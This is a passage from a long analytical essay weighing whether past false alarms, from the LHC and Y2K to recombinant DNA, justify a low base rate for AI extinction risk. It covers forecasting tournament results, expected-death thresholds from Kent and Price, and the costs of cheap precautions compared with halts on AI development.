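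Some lists also include warnings that nobody gave. At the New York Times conference where Kevin Roose spoke about crying wolf, the investor Sarah Guo said that everything from trains to electricity had once seemed like the end of the world. Landau-Taylor, who is also sceptical of AI doom, reports in Palladium that he looked for such fears in the nineteenth century and found none that reached the public. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial society would end, but few other people noticed. Alexander adds that the supposed danger of coffee was that coffee houses would breed revolution, and they did help the revolutionaries in England and France.

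Lists of false alarms can also include dangers that people averted. Palladium's list of failed prophecies includes industrial pollution, which was supposed to make the world uninhabitable. But Landau-Taylor himself says that wealthy countries made industry install filters and build safer landfills in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The claim that pollution would end civilisation was surely exaggerated, but nobody can tell from today's clean rivers how bad things would have become if industry had ignored the warnings. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complains that people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer as a disaster that experts warned about but that never happened.

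A list of extinction warnings also cannot include any that came true, because nobody would be left to record them. Warnings of survivable disasters avoid this problem, but they are often partly right. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy cities, and the war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, but civilisation survived. Palladium scores the prediction as a failure, and points out that the Thirty Years' War killed about as large a share of Europe with pikes and muskets. That is fair to Baldwin's words, but his warning would still have been useful to anyone deciding whether to prepare for an air war.

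Alexander's examples of true warnings have a weakness too. One of his readers knows someone who would object that nobody predicted the Black Death, the Second World War or AIDS long in advance. This objection applies less to tobacco, because doctors had evidence of its harm decades before most governments acted.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published the best-known attempt to check such lists, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* by Hansen and Tickner, who research public health and the environment. They tested a common complaint that officials who act on early warnings end up regulating risks that do not exist. They searched the literature for claims of false alarms and over-regulation, interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases. For each case, they looked for conclusions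 from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national agencies, then published studies.

A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the activity did not pose it. Only four of the 88 cases met this definition, a count that matches the chapter's full list of cases.

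| Verdict of Hansen and Tickner | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
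| False alarm | 4 | The sweetener saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the 1976 American plan to vaccinate everyone against swine flu, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because Southern corn leaf blight was expected to return.

The figure of 4 in 88 is easy to misuse because Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation, so they did not count alarms that led to none as false alarms, even if they were plainly wrong. The fear that the vaccine causes autism is in this group, although large studies found no link. The LHC scare would be too, because no authority restricted the collider. But some alarms in the group were justified, such as the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If every unregulated and undecided case were a false alarm, the total would be 47.

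The other verdicts are open to dispute as well. The result first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had called many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Cox wrote that a researcher could use such criteria to classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the three researchers found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner admit that the sorting is partly subjective and that others might reach somewhat different totals, but they stand by the main result.

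Some of Hansen and Tickner's four cases were warnings about real dangers, so they are not false alarms in the stricter sense. The corn blight did return in 1971, but it did less damage than the year before, probably because the weather was different. In the swine flu case, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey had fallen ill with a new strain, and one had died. The epidemic never came, and two studies had suggested that the strain was mild, but Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong given what scientists knew at the time.

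Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are few compared with real dangers that people ignored. Their survey cannot establish this, because they started with cases that critics had already labelled false alarms and made no matching count of ignored dangers. But they do show that lists of supposed false alarms are unreliable. If all 88 alarms were false, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 90 chance that the next one is real. If 28 were real, as they judged, it would give 29 in 90, or 32 per cent. Neither figure is a trustworthy base rate, because the sample was selected, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on who classifies the cases.

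The four confirmed cases have little in common. The swine flu alarm relied on theories about the timing of epidemics. The saccharin alarm began with cancer in rats, and scientists later found that the mechanism appeared to be irrelevant to people. Hansen and Tickner conclude from this that each risk is unique and needs its own examination. If that is right even among regulated health risks, knowing why the LHC alarm was false helps little in judging an alarm about AI.

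### Two cases that are hard to classify

People often cite research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, as a model for handling a dangerous technology, and sometimes as a needless scare. The AI Impacts account begins in 1972, when the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but colleagues who feared the bacteria might escape persuaded him to stop. In 1974 a committee he chaired asked scientists to suspend some kinds of experiment, and they did. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California allowed most of the research to go ahead under strict guidelines and ruled out experiments with the most dangerous organisms.

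No disaster followed, but scientists had been taking precautions, so the safe record does not show whether the danger was real. Better evidence came over the following decades, when the authorities relaxed many of the rules and the experiments remained mostly safe. If the rules had been preventing a disaster, relaxing them should have led to some harm. The alarm therefore looks false for ordinary gene-splicing experiments. It may still have been correct about the most dangerous organisms, and nobody has tested that by lifting every restriction.

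The biologists who raised the alarm never sounded very sure of it. Berg said in 2015 that most of the committee had privately thought the risk was small or zero, but that none of them could say it was zero. In 2007 he said that they "overestimated the risks" but had no data and were sensible to be prudent. A warning that an unlikely danger deserves caution is not refuted when the danger turns out to be absent. It is a mistake to count the case as a failed prediction of doom, because the biologists did not predict doom.

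The Y2K bug is hard to classify because people gave two different warnings. Programmers warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would go wrong in January 2000 unless they were repaired. They were right, and they had been making the repairs for years before most of the public heard about the problem. The false alarm came from other people, who insisted at the end of 1999 that the repairs had failed or had come too late, and that essential services would collapse.

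It is less clear how much damage the repairs prevented. A fair test would compare organisations that prepared with those that did not. One Astral Codex Ten reader recalls expecting trouble in the part of the economy that had done nothing, which he estimated at about a quarter. Very little went wrong there, and he still does not know why. Another reader guesses that small firms relied on standard software that the sellers had already fixed. Both accounts are anonymous and deserve little weight, but if the unprepared firms were in fact unharmed, some of the spending was probably unnecessary even though the bug was real.

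When the list of past alarms is short, reclassifying one or two changes the base rate a good deal. If none of ten alarms was true, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is. If recombinant DNA and Y2K are among the ten and are counted as true, the chance rises to 3 in 12.

### The case for a low starting estimate

A sceptic can accept most of this and still reasonably argue that, because people have predicted for more than a century that technology will destroy civilisation and it has not happened, the next such prediction should start with a low probability. Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium makes this argument carefully, partly because he does not claim that the record settles the question. He accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and that people should judge it on its technical merits.

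Landau-Taylor also offers an explanation for why such predictions keep appearing. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, usually with sound reasoning. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, relying on much less well-supported assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread these scenarios without the caveats. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is going from "possible in principle" to "soon", and that AI forecasters make it too.

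This argument is better than citing the LHC, because it identifies a process that would produce alarms at a steady rate whether or not the dangers were real. Like the psychological version of the collider argument, it implies that a prophecy's popularity is poor evidence that the prophecy is true, but it does not show how dangerous AI is.

His eight prophecies also have problems as a base rate. They are not independent, so they provide less evidence than eight separate cases would. Fears of nuclear explosions, fallout and nuclear winter are versions of one worry, and Paul Ehrlich, who popularised the fear of overpopulation, also helped to organise the campaign about nuclear winter. Some of the prophecies are also unresolved, since a nuclear war remains possible.

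Laplace's rule also assumes that the share of true alarms stays constant. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy increases with time and that "we are closer today than in 1918". If so, a record that starts in 1918 will tend to understate the present danger, because earlier technology was less able to end civilisation.

Palladium treats the religious prophecies of earlier centuries as a different phenomenon, because believers expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia and did not expect a machine to destroy it. A sceptic could still count them, and a thousand failures would lower the estimate to about 0.1 per cent. But it would be odd to group forecasts about software with forecasts about the Last Judgement to get a lower estimate.

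Even so, starting low is sensible. Most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong, and it would be strange to start at 1 in 2. Evidence can still raise a low estimate. With fifty failed predictions and a starting estimate of 1 in 52, the odds are 1 to 51. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would bring the odds to 10 to 51, or a probability of about 16 per cent.

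The starting estimate of the risk matters more for AI than it did for the LHC, where the physical evidence was strong enough to outweigh it. The sceptic's long record of false alarms therefore carries more weight in the AI case, though nobody has compiled a version that includes the true alarms.

### Forecasters who start from base rates

Superforecasters usually start with base rates and adjust, whereas specialists know more about the particular case. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Laplace's rule would give the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI after about 260 false alarms in a row, and the AI specialists' 3 per cent after about thirty.

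In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

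By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard language-model tests, and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
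|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the result was between two and four times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would be valid only if the questions were independent. All four depended on how quickly AI in general improved, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

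Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the specialists and superforecasters almost equally accurate. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the specialists were further off. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists may expect rapid progress in whatever field they know, which turned out to be right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

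Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This is a good argument for using base rates in ordinary forecasting. But a formula that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened, so its success on other questions is little evidence about extinction risk.

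The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on the long-term dangers were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can yet cite better accuracy as support for their estimates. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent.

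## What false alarms and missed dangers cost

Neither past alarms nor forecasters can settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, so what to do depends heavily on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm wastes time and money and frightens people, while ignoring a true warning can lead to deaths. Sceptics cite the collider scare as an example of a false alarm, but some writers have taken it as a lesson in caution.

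### What the collider alarm cost

The best-documented loss is the physicists' time, which John Ellis put at months of his colleagues' research. The only evidence for the legal costs is Rothman's claim in Project Syndicate that fighting the lawsuits had cost millions of dollars. He gave no source, and he called the suits "ongoing" in 2013, although the last of the main ones had ended in October 2012. CERN and several governments must have paid lawyers, but no court heard rival experts, so the cases may have been fairly cheap. His figure may be right, but it remains a guess without accounts to confirm it.

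The reports of death threats come from members of the LHC team. The worst harm attributed to the alarm is the suicide of the sixteen-year-old girl in India. Reporters relied on her father, who said that television predictions of doom had frightened her. His account can't establish why she killed herself, so her death is only a possible harm of the alarm.

The alarm did not delay the collider. CERN carried out its safety reviews while building the machine, and a faulty electrical connection caused the long delay after September 2008. Rothman complained that doomsday scenarios distracted people from securing nuclear power plants. That would be a more serious harm than a delay, but he named no plant whose security had suffered.

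Contempt for the critics also did harm. Overcoming Bias' *Anyone who thinks the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world is a t\*\*t* quotes Brian Cox blaming the doomsday claims on "a small group of nutters" who also thought the theory of relativity was a Jewish conspiracy. That description does not fit Plaga or Calogero. Kent argues that when a safety review looks like public relations, all scientists lose credibility on risk, which makes public debate less rational.

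### What sceptics say the AI warnings cost

Some of the harms that sceptics attribute to AI warnings are easier to document than others. Public worry has certainly grown. According to an essay in New Humanist, YouGov polls found that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. In 2024, 39 per cent of Americans said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. But people who give these answers are not necessarily distressed. ChatGPT also came out between the two British polls, so the warnings may not have caused the whole rise.

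The essay mainly warns that frightened governments may claim emergency powers or rush through bad laws, and that the public may be stuck with them after the fear has passed. Governments' responses so far have been mild. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes without legislation, but these could only make recommendations when the essay was written. The European Union's AI Act went through the normal votes and concentrates on high-risk uses, though it has no expiry date. The investor Peter Thiel, who warned early about overregulation driven by fear, has money in several AI companies, which is a reason to check his argument but not to ignore it.

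The complaint about distraction became prominent in June 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that this absurdly assumes people cannot worry about two things at once. Huw Price, a philosopher, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, was then its director. They add that the two kinds of harm are connected, since societies will be worse at dealing with every other threat if, for example, addictive software damages people's mental health. This is a good reply to the claim that one worry must drive out the other, but budgets are limited, and funding one kind of research sometimes takes money from the other.

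Violence is the gravest harm on the list. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a bottle of burning fuel at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. According to a federal complaint cited in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026), the accused, a 20-year-old from Texas, had written about AI and "our impending extinction". Police say he also went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He had not been tried by 8 July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026).

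If the prosecutors are right, warnings about AI influenced the choice of target by the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home. He had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026), the group condemned the attack and said that he had posted 34 messages in about two years, one of which led moderators to warn him. It also argued that people with real concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to pursue them, an argument in which PauseAI has an obvious interest. The attack is a reason to word warnings carefully, especially those about named people, since an essay by the accused blamed "a few insecure men at the top", but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

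Other attacks cannot clearly be attributed to warnings about extinction. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) treats a shot fired from a car near Altman's house two days later as part of the backlash against AI. But police booked the two detainees for negligent discharge of a gun, and the article gives no motive. It also describes a shooting in which about 13 shots were fired at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, with a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Residents had opposed a new data centre there, and the note did not mention extinction.

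Slowing useful work could do more harm than all of this. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of AI, told New Humanist that superintelligent AI is "the big unlock" for the future and that any really great future must pass through it. If AI could cure common diseases, people who might have lived would die during every year of delay.

### Kent's arithmetic

People have also used the collider case to argue for caution. When a physicist called the doomsday idea "ridiculous" in 2008, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on* asked whether he meant impossible or only very unlikely, and argued that a low probability was not enough to dismiss the risk. It also argued that nobody has the right to gamble with everything good in the present and future. That principle would forbid almost anything unless it included a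 threshold for how likely the harm must be.

Kent had looked for the threshold in 2003 and found that nobody had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He measured risk in expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In 1999 three theorists at CERN had put the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC below two in a hundred million over ten years. With 6 billion people alive, that limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven physicists' most cautious limit, one in a hundred thousand after they had refined their calculation, allowed up to 60,000.

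He then imagined that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through radiation, and thought that no government would have approved it. A standard assumption in risk analysis is that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as the certain loss of the number of people it would kill on average. A strangelet risk equal to the limit would therefore have been at least as unacceptable. Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But without multiplying the two numbers, it is hard to see how anyone could compare a small chance of losing everyone with a larger chance of losing a few.

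The three theorists had also claimed that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each had a two in a hundred million chance of causing a catastrophe, the average number of catastrophes would be one and the Earth would probably not survive.

To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste. Regulators would not accept a yearly risk above one in a million for a hazard that might kill about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. The same standard for a hazard that might kill 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a thousand trillion. If future generations count as well, and about 10¹⁷ people live over the Earth's next billion years, the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

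Kent stressed that 120 and 60,000 are upper limits. The real risk was zero if physicists understood strange matter correctly. He objected that the evidence from the Moon and stars was not reassuring by itself. In a note added in 2015, he pointed out that a risk at the Brookhaven limit would still have left the Moon a 37 per cent chance of surviving to the present, so its survival was not clear evidence against a risk that large.

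No published argument could meet Kent's own standard by showing that a risk is below 10⁻²² a year, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger. He did not discuss this problem. Even the less strict 10⁻¹⁵ that Robert Houston demanded of CERN would require near certainty that nothing harmful follows if the argument is wrong. Kent conceded that critics might call his limits "impossibly Utopian", but answered that regulators should first try to meet stricter limits and reconsider if they proved unworkable. For RHIC, he thought that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have greatly reduced the limit.

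People at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a more lenient test, under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent rejected this test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

### Price's low bar

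Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks *Nature*'s editors overlooked this when they called talk of extinction "fearmongering". Price does not mention the collider. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

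Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. On the night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after a NASA official asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about one in 100.

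Price admits that the cases differ, since the Thiokol engineers had designed the part that failed and an institution had the job of listening to them. Like the people who cite the LHC, he chose his example after he knew how it ended, so it does not show how often managers ignore a sound warning. But his argument does not depend on the mistake being common. A hospital sends many healthy people with chest pain for heart tests because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is so much worse. He borrows that example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts it with criminal courts, which would rather free the guilty than convict the innocent.

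Price concludes that people who dismiss the risk from AI have to meet a much higher standard than people who want others to take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation as a guide to how much risk is acceptable. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight, which he offers as a "very crude upper bound" for a technology that threatens the species. With today's population of about 8 billion, a one-in-10-million risk of extinction amounts to about 800 expected deaths.

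| Probability that everyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand trillion (Kent's yearly standard) | 0.000008 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1 in 50 million (the 1999 limit on strangelets) | 160 |
| 1 in 10 million (Price's upper bound) | 800 |
| 0.38 per cent (superforecasters' median for AI in 2022) | about 30 million |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million |

Kent would have found Price's bound far too loose, since nobody would license a product that was certain to kill 800 people. Both figures are still tiny compared with the forecasts for AI. Even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, gave a probability that implies about 30 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that figure cannot reasonably call AI risk a distraction, but someone who thinks the probability is one in a trillion reasonably could.

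Price also worries about people who never speak up. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject becomes so disreputable that scientists who examine it risk their own standing. His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can produce useful energy near room temperature. In 2015 he was hopeful about a reactor promoted by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi, but no working product has reached the market. Price had granted that most fringe ideas fail, but he argues that someone should still look, because a missed catastrophe does far more harm than a wasted investigation. The insults that physicists aimed at the LHC's critics are the kind of treatment he has in mind.

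### Tiny probabilities and shaky numbers

This reasoning can seem to justify anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill billions of people by magic if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the number of lives is large enough, the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet. Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives creates the same problem for science. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, so a critic could stop any new experiment by imagining a disaster that unlikely.

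Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection and says that any practical reply must rely on the expertise of the people who give the warning. He thinks the objection does not matter for AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That is correct as far as it goes, since someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 is no more a victim of Pascal's mugging than a driver who wears a seat belt. But the answer depends entirely on the claimed probabilities, and the mugger could also claim that his threat is 10 per cent likely to be real.

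A plausibility threshold like Leben's would exclude the mugger, though its exact position is arbitrary. Another partial answer is that there are tiny probabilities of great benefit as well as of disaster. Kent notes that RHIC had some small chance of leading to a discovery that would save a great many lives, and that this chance need not be smaller than 10⁻¹⁵. If no evidence favours the disaster over the benefit, the two roughly cancel. They don't cancel when there is a specific mechanism and some evidence for one of them, as engineers had for O-ring failure.

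The other weak point is the probability, since multiplying a forecast of AI extinction by 8 billion does not make it more reliable. A range from one in a million to 10 per cent becomes 8,000 to 800 million expected deaths. Price replies that NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that rough estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice. But the engineers had data about cold seals and had to decide about a launch the next morning. Estimates for AI vary so widely that expected deaths can show why the question matters but not what to do about it.

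### Cheap precautions and expensive ones

How exact the estimate has to be depends on how much the precaution costs. A measure that causes C deaths, or uses money that could have prevented them, is worth taking if it lowers the probability of losing N lives by more than C/N. Suppose an independent safety review costs 80 million dollars and a government will spend about 10 million dollars to save one life, which is close to the figure American agencies use. The cost of the review is then equivalent to 8 lives. Since extinction would kill about 8 billion people, the review is worth funding if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in a billion.

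A halt would do far more harm. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually let doctors prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. The delay would be worth it only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the delay would have to lower that probability by more than about 1 in 1,300.

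Suppose that either measure would remove a thousandth of the danger. For a person who puts the danger at one in a million, the review just breaks even and the halt is indefensible. For a person who puts it at 10 per cent, both are worth it on the lower estimate of AI's medical benefits, though not on the higher one. The two people can agree on the review while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, but they cannot agree on the halt until they have better estimates of the danger and of how much a halt would reduce it. A halt in only one country might reduce it very little.

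In the collider dispute, nobody needed a firm probability of disaster to justify asking Giddings and Mangano to check what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Equivalent precautions for AI include outside review of the most capable models before release, prompt reports of accidents, and protection for employees who give warnings, as the Thiokol engineers did. Another is agreement on acceptable risks before a project starts, which Kent wanted for physics. Such limits are easy to discuss, but a strict one would amount to a halt if nobody could show that a system met it. These measures would also help against dangers much smaller than extinction, so the case for them doesn't depend on the least certain estimates, but they are useful only if the reviewers can change the outcome.

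*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes putting a price on the risk of experiments with dangerous flu viruses, either through an official assessment or by requiring laboratories to buy liability insurance. Research would go ahead if it was worth that extra cost. An official study had estimated the risks of these experiments in numbers, but not the benefits. Insurers could price AI accidents such as a break-in at another company, but they could not sensibly price extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. That would leave the task to an official assessor, who would need the missing estimate of extinction risk.

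Bans on releasing models, moratoria lasting years and emergency powers need the firmest estimates of danger, because they heavily burden people who may reasonably doubt it. Making these measures temporary reduces the harm if the estimates are wrong. New Humanist's essay recommends that new AI laws be limited in scope and reversible, and a ban that expires unless legislators renew it is easier to defend on uncertain evidence than a permanent one.
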